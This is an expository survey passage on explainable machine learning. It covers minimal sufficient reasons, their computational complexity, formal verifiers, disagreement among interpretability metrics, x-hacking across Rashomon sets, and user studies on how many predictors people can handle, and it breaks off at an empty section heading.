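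*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find a minimal reason, which is to start with all the predictors and try removing them one at a time. A predictor goes back in if the remaining set is not sufficient without it. The result depends on the order. With five predictors, starting with x5 and working down to x1 leaves x1 and x2. Trying x2 first and then x3 leaves x1, x4 and x5, and trying x1 first leaves the other four.

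### When high probability is enough

Guaranteeing a prediction in every case may require fixing many predictors just to rule out a few rare combinations that would change it. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues require only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the other predictors take random values. For the applicant with +1 on every predictor, fixing x1 alone preserves the approval in 7 of 8 cases. The approval is lost only when x2 and x3 are both −1 and x4 and x5 differ. One predictor is therefore enough at δ = 0.85, while two are needed at δ = 0.9.

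The reduction can be far larger. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, consider a linear model with a thousand predictors, each 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model accepts a case whose total is at least 1,250. If every predictor is 1, a sufficient reason needs the first one and any 250 of the rest. But the first alone preserves the prediction with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be 1 by chance and only 250 have to be. Because of the same effect, a slightly higher δ can lengthen the shortest explanation, and Subercaseaux and his co-authors prove that it can do so by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of predictors.

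They illustrate the idea with a bank customer whose loan application is refused. A reason with δ = 0.95 is supposed to mean that 95% of applicants who share her values on the named predictors would be refused too. But their definition draws the values of the other predictors uniformly at random, so the 95% applies to real applicants only if their values on those predictors are also uniformly distributed.

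Under the strict definition, a sufficient reason stays sufficient when a predictor is added, but this can fail under the probabilistic one. For the refused applicant with +1 on x1 and x4 and −1 on the rest, fixing x2 makes refusal 62.5% likely, but fixing x1 as well lowers this to 25%, because x1 counts in the applicant's favor. Removing predictors one at a time may therefore stop too early, at a set where removing any single predictor takes the probability below δ but removing some pair together would not. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) accepts such sets, which it calls locally minimal, as a practical substitute.

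Anchors and sufficient input subsets are two widely used approximations. An anchor, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced after LIME, is an if-then rule that preserves the prediction with at least a required probability, or precision. The method adds one condition at a time, estimates the precision from random samples, and prefers rules that apply to many cases. In the loan model, "if x1 is +1, approve" is an anchor at a required precision of 85% and covers half of all applicants. At 95%, the rule needs a second condition and covers only a quarter. Carter and colleagues' method of sufficient input subsets masks the inputs one by one, starting with those that matter least, then restores them in reverse order until the model's score passes a threshold.

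Neither method checks every combination. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested both on 100 images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They checked whether the sets were sufficient when the remaining pixels could change only slightly. Anchors passed for 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs, and sufficient input subsets for 0% and 6%. Neither passed for more than 25% of the digits. The test is harsh on anchors, which are only meant to be sufficient with high probability, but it shows that users shouldn't treat them as guarantees. Both methods took about a second or less per image, while the verified explanations took two minutes on average for a digit and almost three hours for a traffic sign.

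### How hard it is to find a short reason

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) defined one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions with less work. They compared linear models, decision trees and neural networks that use yes-or-no predictors. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to combinations of models. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

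| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | fast | fast | hard (coNP-complete) | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | fast | hard (NP-complete) | harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Count how many combinations of the free predictors give a positive prediction | hard (#P-complete) | fast | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

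In a linear model, each predictor moves the score towards or away from the prediction by a fixed amount. A computer can find a minimum reason by adding predictors in order of how strongly they support the prediction, until the set is sufficient. Unlike ranking by absolute importance, this order puts predictors that oppose the prediction last.

For a tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of predictors fixes the prediction. The computer follows every branch that agrees with the fixed values and checks whether all the leaves it reaches hold the same class. Finding the smallest such set is hard because there are so many possible sets. For a neural network, even checking one set may mean searching a huge number of inputs, so finding the smallest set involves one hard search inside another.

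The last row of the table reverses the order of linear models and trees, so which is more interpretable in this sense depends on the question, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain, but only for a different question, how few predictors have to change to alter the prediction. Under standard assumptions and with limits on the size of the weights, that question is easier to answer for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

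Wäldchen and colleagues show that the probabilistic version is harder still for general classifiers. Computing the exact probability for even one set is hard, though sampling works unless the true probability is very close to δ. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of sets to search. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of predictors and α is any positive number. This means that fast methods can guarantee little better than returning all d predictors, which is at most a factor of d too long.

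Minimal sets are easier to find for some types of model. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the probabilistic definition so that a computer can quickly find minimal sets for decision trees. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the predictors by their support for the prediction, estimate probabilities by sampling, and use a binary search to find how many predictors are needed. They replace δ with a random value from a small interval around it, so that the threshold is unlikely to be too close to one of the probabilities for sampling to show which is larger. The method is fast in theory, but they concede that it already takes a lot of computation for 500 predictors if the interval extends 0.1 on either side of δ and the chance of failure is 1%.

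A set of predictors for the whole dataset is easier to find than a reason for one applicant's prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) averages the probability of keeping the prediction over all cases and proves that adding a predictor to the fixed set never lowers this average. In the loan model, the average is 78% with x1 fixed, 81% with x1 and x2 fixed, and 88% with x1, x2 and x3 fixed. Removing predictors one at a time therefore always finds a minimal set for the whole dataset, and for a fixed dataset this is fast even for a neural network. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason for a single prediction is still hard, even for a decision tree.

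These hardness results all concern the worst case, so we can't use them to predict how long a search will take on a particular trained model. But they explain why practical tools usually find a minimal reason instead of a minimum one.

### What makes an ensemble hard to explain

Bassan, Amir and colleagues asked whether an ensemble, such as a random forest, is hard to explain because of the size of its members or because of their number. They found that all five questions they studied stay hard even when every tree is limited to a small fixed size, if the number of trees is unlimited.

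Reducing the number of trees helps. For a fixed number of trees, a computer can quickly check whether a set is sufficient and can find a minimal reason. Finding a minimum reason remains hard, as it is even for a single tree. The running time depends on the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree, because each combination determines a vote. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can go through, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each give about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

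Checking whether a set of predictors fixes the prediction is easy for one linear model but hard for an ensemble of only two. With five linear models, finding the smallest such set is as hard as it is for a neural network. Neither task is harder for an ensemble of neural networks than for a single one, because a computer can quickly merge the ensemble into one larger network.

### How solvers find a reason

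For tree ensembles, researchers translate the model into logical formulas that state which predictor values lead to which leaf and how the leaves' votes add up. To test whether a set of predictors is sufficient, a program fixes their values and uses a general-purpose solver to search for values of the other predictors that would change the prediction. If none exist, the set is sufficient. A random forest can be written as a pure yes-or-no formula for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, while boosted trees, whose leaves contribute numbers, need solvers that can also handle sums.

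A solver can also find a minimum reason by collecting contrastive reasons and searching for the smallest set that includes at least one predictor from each. A sufficient reason must include these predictors, because otherwise changing only the free predictors could reverse the prediction. For the applicant with +1 on everything, the minimal contrastive reasons are the four pairs that include x1, plus {x2, x3, x4} and {x2, x3, x5}. The smallest sets that share a predictor with all six are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which are the two minimum reasons.

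A program called a verifier tests whether a set of predictors is sufficient for a neural network's prediction. Exact verifiers are slow, so many tools instead compute bounds on the outputs. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the set is sufficient. If the bounds overlap, the test is inconclusive. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge units that behave alike into a smaller network whose bounds enclose the outputs of the original. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. When the test on the small network is inconclusive, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. The method cut computation time by 41% for digits, 36% for photographs and 56% for traffic signs.

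*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing the pixels one by one. Freeing several predictors at once can change the prediction even when freeing any one of them would not. In the loan model, the applicant with +1 on everything stays approved if any one of the five predictors is freed, but could be rejected if all five are. FAME therefore calculates how far freeing each predictor could lower the score and frees as many as the margin allows.

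With the loan model's score of 7, freeing x3 can reduce the margin by 2, and freeing x4 and x5 together can also reduce it by 2. Freeing x2 as well could reduce it by another 4, which is more than remains, so x1 and x2 stay fixed. The method is cautious because adding up separate worst cases can overstate the total reduction. If x4 and x5 each counted for 2, freeing x2, x4 and x5 would appear to reduce the margin by 8 instead of 6, and the method would miss the reason {x1, x3}.

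Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on a laptop-class processor. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
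| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found shorter explanations on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied it to a ResNet, a deeper type of network, and believe they were the first to produce guaranteed explanations for one. But even the shortest explanations, which averaged 114 of a digit's 784 pixels, are long. The guarantee also covers only changes of at most 0.05 to each free pixel for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

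### Counting questions until the answer is settled

A sufficient reason is chosen by someone who already knows every predictor's value. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) instead counts the average number of questions needed to determine the prediction, starting with no information. The user first supplies a set of meaningful yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. The method then selects questions from this set one at a time, and those questions and their answers form the explanation.

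In the loan model, the best strategy is to ask about x1 and then x2. Half of the time they have the same sign, which settles the decision. Otherwise x3 settles it half of the time, and the remaining cases need both x4 and x5. This strategy takes three questions on average, while a minimum sufficient reason contains 2.4 predictors on average. The strategy takes more because the questioner can't know in advance which answers will matter. For the refused applicant, the questioner has to ask all five questions, including the one about x1, although the other four answers are enough to justify the refusal.

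Finding the best strategy is usually too hard, so at each step Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcome the most. They estimate this reduction by training a separate model of how answers and outcomes vary together. Their measure describes a predictor built from these questions, not an existing black box. The explanations can also be long, as identifying the topic of a HuffPost news item took about 199 questions on average.

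### Impossible inputs and unreadable reasons

A strict guarantee covers every combination of values, including combinations that no real applicant has. Suppose nobody who applies for a loan has −1 on both x2 and x3. Then x1 = +1 is enough for approval, because an applicant with that value can be refused only if x2 and x3 are both −1. The strict definition still requires a second predictor. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that researchers often criticise strict reasons as too long or uninformative because of this kind of rigidity. The problem is worse for a whole model, where a strict global reason must include every predictor that ever affects a decision. For the loan model that means all five, so the result adds nothing to a count of the predictors used.

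Yaacov and colleagues avoid impossible inputs when they explain predictions about business processes, such as the course of a patient's treatment. If organ failure caused a cardiac arrest, removing the arrest but keeping the organ failure makes little sense. Their method considers only sequences of events that a simulator of the process can produce. On 22 datasets, its explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. However, the method can't guarantee that the chosen predictors fix the prediction, because it examines only a sample of the possible sequences. The result also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

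Ease of computation is also a poor guide to what people find easy to understand. Subercaseaux and colleagues' thousand-predictor model is linear, so a computer finds its minimum reason almost at once, but that reason lists 251 predictors. Minimum reasons are harder to compute for decision trees, yet a person can read a short sufficient reason directly from the path a case takes through a small tree. Following the advice to prefer a few deep trees over many shallow ones saves computing time but gives the reader longer paths. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right one, and they point out that most definitions of interpretability refer to people.

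## Whether the metrics agree

Researchers have proposed too many metrics to apply them all to one model. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They left out evaluations with human participants and sorted the other metrics into 41 groups by what they measure and how. At least half of these groups draw on five or fewer papers, and eight on only one.

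### Parsimony and six other goals

The review assigns each group to one or more of seven goals:

- Parsimony: the explanation is short.
- Plausibility: it fits what people expect.
- Fidelity: it reflects how the model actually reaches its output.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeating the procedure on the same case gives the same explanation.
- Coverage: every case gets an explanation.
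- Efficiency: the method is fast and works for many types of model.

Five of the 41 groups concern parsimony. The largest, with 51 papers, measures the size of an explanation. The others measure how much rules overlap, whether the highlighted parts of an image form one compact region, how much of the input's detail an explanation retains, and how little a case must change to get a different prediction. Fidelity has 21 groups, three of which address it only partly.

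Dembinsky and colleagues rank fidelity first, because an explanation that doesn't have to be correct can be completely arbitrary. Continuity and consistency come next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They acknowledge that the order depends on the use and say parsimony is often the most practical consideration. They did not test the metrics on data, and they note that few metrics have a threshold for a good score.

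Metrics for explanation size include the number of predictors with nonzero importance, the number with importance above a threshold, entropy and the Gini index. These metrics share a purpose, but they can rank two models in opposite orders.

### Two loan models, eight scores

Metrics on different scales still agree if they rank models in the same order. The table compares the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, with a majority vote that approves an applicant when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are +1. The majority vote's score is x1 + x2 + x3.

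| Metric | Example model | Majority vote | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors used | 5 | 3 | Majority vote |
| Interaction strength | 0.07 | 0 | Majority vote |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Predictors holding 80% of the importance | 2 | 3 | Example model |
| Effective number of predictors | 2.9 | 3.0 | Example model |
| Decisions reproduced from one predictor | 87.5% | 75% | Example model |
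| Average size of a minimum sufficient reason | 2.4 | 2 | Majority vote |
| Average number of questions to settle a decision | 3 | 2.5 | Majority vote |

The importance figures use Shapley shares of variance. With permutation importance and squared error instead, the effective number is 3.3 for the example model and still 3.0 for the majority vote. This reverses the order of the two models even though the metric is the same.

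The metrics disagree mostly because they treat small effects differently. The example model does well on metrics that allow some loss, because x1 outweighs everything else, but worse on those that require an exact account of every decision, because x4 and x5 occasionally matter. Someone who wants the gist of a model and someone who has to justify every refusal could reasonably prefer different models.

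### Rank correlations on real data

Researchers usually measure agreement between metrics with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two metrics produce the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly reversed, and 0 when they are unrelated.

In Molnar and colleagues' scores for seven models on four datasets, the rank correlation between the number of predictors and interaction strength is −0.37 for bike rentals, −0.08 for Boston housing, and 0.23 for both superconductors and abalone. The correlation between the number of predictors and main effect complexity ranges from −0.73 for abalone to 0.55 for superconductors. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but using few predictors clearly doesn't guarantee weak interactions or linear main effects. Molnar and colleagues designed the three measures to capture different properties, so disagreement between them isn't a flaw.

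Published comparisons mostly rank explanation methods rather than models. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks 17 methods by 20 metrics of faithfulness (another word for fidelity), robustness and complexity. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes, comes second on one faithfulness metric and 16th on another. LIME comes last on five of the eleven faithfulness metrics and no higher than ninth on any, but it does better on the three complexity metrics, where its average rank is 6.7.

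The three complexity metrics in that benchmark rank LIME almost the same. Agreement is weaker in *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents. Its three complexity metrics have rank correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 with each other. Five of its faithfulness metrics correlate strongly, but two others do not correlate with the rest. One of these two is infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output after small changes to the input.

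Even two versions of one metric may disagree. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) introduces rank-based versions of established metrics and compares them with the originals on explanations of credit decisions. For the complexity metric, the two versions correlate at 0.78 and 0.74 on two datasets but only 0.56 on a third.

Selbæk and Hammer compared five established metrics with their own fidelity score, which measures how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from an explanation. For each dataset, model and data split, they ranked partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME by each metric. Their score had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity, but 0.00 with entropy and 0.01 with the Gini index, which both measure how concentrated an explanation is. A method's rank on concentration therefore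 doesn't help a user predict which method best describes the model.

A correlation of zero is a good reason to report parsimony and fidelity separately, but a positive correlation does not prove that a metric works. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, infidelity detected heavy random noise 96% of the time. But when they shuffled the values along each curve, the intact explanation got the better infidelity score only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged, and infidelity mostly responds to size. This kind of test is more informative than a correlation because the researcher knows in advance which explanation is better.

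### Combining metrics in one score

Combining the metrics into a single score would avoid choosing between their rankings, but someone would have to decide how much each metric counts. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals for weighted sums, harmonic means and comparisons with random or perfect explanations, but no consensus on which to use.

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, start from cognitive chunks, the pieces of information a person has to relate to each other to understand an explanation. Their score is

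E = w1/Ni + w2/No + w3(1 − I),

where Ni is the number of chunks that enter the model, No is the number in the explanation, and I is the strength of the interactions, from 0 to 1. The weights add up to one. By default each is a third, but users can change them to suit a field such as health care or finance.

Islam and colleagues applied the formula to models that predict mortgage bankruptcy from three sets of predictors. They chose the second set to match the "five C's" that lenders use to assess credit risk (character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle). They built the third set by combining the predictors in the second into one for each C.

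| Predictors | Ni | No | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.170 |
| Chosen to match the five C's | 7 | 7 | 0.523 | 0.254 |
| One built for each C | 7 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.272 |

This ranking stays the same under almost any change of weights. The original predictors have the worst value in every column, so they always come last. The other two sets change places only if the weight on interactions is about 32 times the weight on the length of the explanation.

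The metrics hardly conflict in this case, but they do for the two loan models. If each explanation names enough predictors to cover 80% of the importance, the example model needs two and the majority vote needs three. With equal weights on the three terms, the majority vote scores higher, at 0.556 to 0.544. If the length of the explanation gets half the weight and the other two terms get a quarter each, the example model scores higher, at 0.533 to 0.500.

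Shortening a long explanation also raises the formula's score only slightly. Interactions alone account for 87% of the 30-predictor model's score. Halving both Ni and No to 15 would raise that score by only 0.022, although most readers would notice the difference between 30 predictors and 15.

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four measures: the difference in performance between the explanation's logic and the model (D), the number of rules in the explanation (R), the number of predictors used to generate it (F), and its stability (S). Combining these into one ranking requires deciding how many extra predictors a gain in performance justifies.

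Suppose all of the example model's decisions are correct. An explanation that uses only x1 is right for 87.5% of applicants, so its D is 12.5 percentage points and its F is 1. An exact explanation has a D of zero and an F of 5. If only D and F count, the short explanation is better when adding a predictor is considered worse than raising D by about 3.1 points, and the exact one is better when it is considered less bad than that. The definitions of the four measures don't specify how to weigh predictors against points of D.

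In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) rank models without numerical weights. They order models first by type, using interpretability rankings from the literature, and then by number of parameters within each type. They used this ranking to compare models that predict daily bicycle traffic in four cities. Among models that people can interpret directly, those ranked less interpretable tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among black boxes, the correlation was −0.05.

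Sorting by model type first gives the type unlimited weight. If linear models rank above trees, a linear model with a thousand coefficients counts as more interpretable than a tree with two leaves, which is the judgement Lipton objected to. Swapping two types in the ranking also moves every model of those types. Obster and colleagues acknowledge that the order of types is subjective and that the published rankings they used are inconsistent, and they let users change the order. They also argue that the link with predictive performance validates the scale, but this argument is weak because they built the scale to find out whether interpretability and performance are linked.

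Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) treat the dependence on weights as an advantage in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*. They score eight models pretrained for tabular data on six dimensions, including interpretability, privacy and fairness, and users adjust the weights to their clinical priorities. The same metrics produced different rankings for iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction. Such a score can help a hospital apply its own priorities consistently, but a published ranking means little unless the weights are published too.

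### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even if everyone used the same metric, the result would depend on which model the analyst chose to explain. Suppose the example formula describes actual repayment instead of a model, so applicants repay their loans exactly when f is positive. One bank approves everyone with x1 = +1, and another uses the majority vote. Both make the right decision for 28 of the 32 possible applicants. The first bank's model is explained as "x1" and the second's as "x1, x2 and x3, equally". If x3 is the applicant's sex, only the second bank discriminates. Both explanations are correct about their models, but neither mentions x4 and x5, which also affect repayment.

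This is Breiman's Rashomon effect, which the Rashomon set makes precise. If M(h) is the performance of model h, and h0 is the best model found, the set contains every model h for which

M(h) ≥ M(h0) − ε,

where ε is the loss of performance that the analyst regards as negligible.

An analyst can exploit this freedom by training many models and reporting the one with the most convenient explanation. This practice, known as x-hacking, is easy with AutoML software, which trains many models automatically and normally returns only the best. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) measured how much x-hacking two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, allow.

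Explanation hackability is one minus the highest share of models in the Rashomon set that rank the same predictor among their k most important. If that share is 40%, the hackability is 0.6.

Woźnica and colleagues ran AutoGluon and H2O on 30 datasets with two possible outcomes and reported results for 28, because training failed on the other two. Each package had two hours for each of four data splits. With a small ε, hackability was close to zero on most datasets for AutoGluon, but higher and more varied for H2O. The gap remained at larger values of ε. AutoGluon's Rashomon sets were larger, but their models made more similar predictions, so the number of near-best models is a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

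The difference between the packages may partly come from the set-up. H2O could train at most 20 models because larger runs exhausted the computer's memory. The researchers also used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but weight-based importance for H2O's deep learning models. The importance method can change the order of predictors even within one model, so some of H2O's apparent disagreement may come from mixing methods.

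The definition is also lenient, because a score of zero requires agreement on only one predictor. Woźnica and colleagues hold that "no narrative manipulation is possible" at that score, but suppose three equally accurate loan models have the top-two lists {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}, where x2 is the applicant's sex. Their hackability is zero because all three lists contain x1, yet a bank can still report a model whose list leaves out sex.

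The score also cannot reach 1, the value at which the definition would allow any explanation. Each model lists k of the p predictors, so at least one predictor must appear in at least k/p of the lists. With ten predictors and k = 3, the maximum score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Scores from datasets with different numbers of predictors are therefore not directly comparable.

A short list of predictors may therefore describe the problem badly even if it describes the chosen model well. A researcher who wants to know what drives loan repayment would learn more from the predictors that recur throughout the Rashomon set than from the model in the set with the fewest predictors.

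### Gaming a metric

X-hacking changes the model to get a better explanation. A developer can also keep the model and shorten its explanation until it is no longer accurate. In Islam and colleagues' formula with equal weights, naming only x1 instead of both x1 and x2 raises the example model's score from 0.544 to 0.711. The formula has no term for fidelity, so it does not penalize the omission.

Dembinsky and colleagues show that trivial explanations can do well on several goals. An explanation that names the same concept for every input is short, stays the same across similar cases, and doesn't change when repeated. A lender using one would tell every applicant that x1 decided the outcome, including the refused applicant for whom x1 was favorable. Another trivial explanation highlights an entire image, which leaves out nothing relevant but isn't short and probably isn't correct.

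Researchers can game a metric without bad intentions. Some methods construct an explanation by optimising a metric, and researchers then evaluate the explanation with the same metric. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Reporting size and fidelity together exposes the crudest ways of gaming either metric. In the example model, one predictor explains 60% of the variance and two explain 87%, so readers can see how much fidelity is lost by using only one. Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend comparing explanations with random ones. A randomly chosen predictor explains 19% of the variance on average, so x1 is far better than chance.

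A developer can still choose the more flattering fidelity measure, reporting that x1 reproduces 87.5% of decisions rather than that it explains 60% of the variance. Fixing the measure in advance and publishing fidelity for every explanation size would prevent this, but average fidelity still wouldn't show which applicants get the wrong explanation.

Size and fidelity also depend on what counts as a predictor. An explanation that names only the bank's ready-made "credit rating" has a size of one and perfect fidelity, while duplicated columns can make an explanation longer. Tracing each predictor back to the original data would reveal both problems, but neither size nor fidelity measures whether a person understands the explanation.

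An auditor also cannot tell from the two numbers how the developer selected the model. The bank that approves everyone with x1 = +1 can truthfully report one predictor and 100% fidelity. The auditor needs the other models the bank trained, or at least the share of near-best models that rely on the same predictors, to learn that a majority vote would have been equally accurate.

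## How many predictors are few enough for people

Every metric described so far depends on the assumption that people understand an explanation better when it names fewer predictors. Researchers have relied on this assumption far more often than they have tested it. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on using typical cases to explain predictions from tabular data, still lists experiments on explanation size as future work. Several other recent user studies vary something else, such as which predictors an explanation names or how correct it is. Much of the direct evidence on size comes from three research groups that published in 2018 and 2019.

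These researchers measured different outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they follow its advice, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they make better decisions. Using few predictors clearly helps people predict the output, at least when they can see how the model uses those predictors. There is little evidence so far that it helps with the other three outcomes.

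### Limits of memory

People who want a maximum length for explanations often cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four. *Overlooked and Underutilized* calls for a counterpart to Miller's "7 ± 2" for tabular data.

Neither number translates directly into a number of predictors, because people can group several facts into one item. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*).

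The limit also applies to what people remember without looking, but an applicant can reread a letter from the bank. To check the bank's calculation for the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, she can add the terms one at a time and remember only the running total. For the last term she also needs x4 and x5, so she never has to remember more than three numbers at once. A sum of a hundred separate terms would take longer but need no more memory. Memory limits are therefore a better argument against interactions among many predictors than against long lists of separate terms.

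### Two predictors or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed test of the number of predictors. It reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance to the subway. The model used all eight facts for some participants and only bathrooms and floor area for others. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw a black box.

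The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for all but one of the apartments shown, so the groups differed almost only in how the model looked. In the first experiment, they assigned 1,250 people to these four conditions or to a fifth with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

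### Predicting the output

People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The groups' average errors differed by up to $129,000, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

People who saw eight coefficients guessed worse than the other three groups, two of which could not see inside the model. Showing people the coefficients seems to help when the model has two predictors and hurt when it has eight. But the eight-predictor model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and this may have confused people regardless of how many predictors there were.

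Lage and colleagues wrote explanations as if-then rules, varying their length between two, five and ten lines but keeping the number of relevant facts at three. Participants used the rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Depending on the question, they had to make a recommendation, judge whether a given recommendation was right, or judge whether changing one fact would change the answer.

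Each additional line added about one second to the response time, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. Length had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably led to slower answers rather than more errors. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits across six experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who find such rules hard at any length.

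New concepts slowed people down more than additional lines did. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the explanation named a concept than when it spelled the concept out within the rules. This matters for the bank's option of computing z = x4·x5 in advance, which shortens the list of predictors by one but gives the reader a new concept to learn.

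The question people had to answer mattered even more, so an explanation short enough for one purpose may be too long for another. In the experiments on length, people needed 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a change to the input would alter a recommendation than to work one out, and they made more mistakes.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. The models had two to five predictors. Participants calculated the output for one case, then said what it would be after a small change to one predictor. The table shows how many of the 930 participants in the analysis answered correctly.

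| Model | Original case | After the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The neural network had only three units in its hidden layer and at most five predictors, yet people did no better than chance at predicting the effect of a change. Some took more than 30 minutes to calculate its output for the original case. Few predictors do not by themselves make a model easy to work through.

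Slack and colleagues instead measured the work by counting the operations a computer performs to reach the output. One of their decision trees, with two predictors, takes 17 operations for one case and 32 for another that follows a longer path. Participants took longer as the number of operations increased. Their accuracy also fell, but that trend was clear only for decision trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operations, which may have hidden a similar trend.

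Shortening an explanation can also make it less correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people could predict an AI system's decisions from explanations of varying correctness. A moderate loss of correctness lowered their accuracy, and further losses made little difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the decisions well. The study did not vary explanation length, but its results suggest that a small loss of fidelity may hurt readers' predictions more than the fidelity score indicates.

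The song recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues favored complete explanations over strictly correct ones, which is a reason to include more predictors, though people lost trust when explanations were too inaccurate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study with 25 participants that recommended removing irrelevant predictors to improve people's understanding of an AI system. These findings are compatible because readers lose nothing when an explanation omits a predictor that the model ignores, whereas an explanation of the loan model that omits x4 and x5 leaves out an interaction that can reverse the decision.

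The choice of predictors matters as well as their number, since two technical ratios may well be harder to understand than five everyday facts. Rossberg (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, had people rate predictors by whether they would understand a loan decision that the bank justified with them. Using understandable predictors changed some of the ratings people gave explanations. Rossberg suggests interviews to find out how the number of specialised terms affects readers.

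### Trusting and following the model

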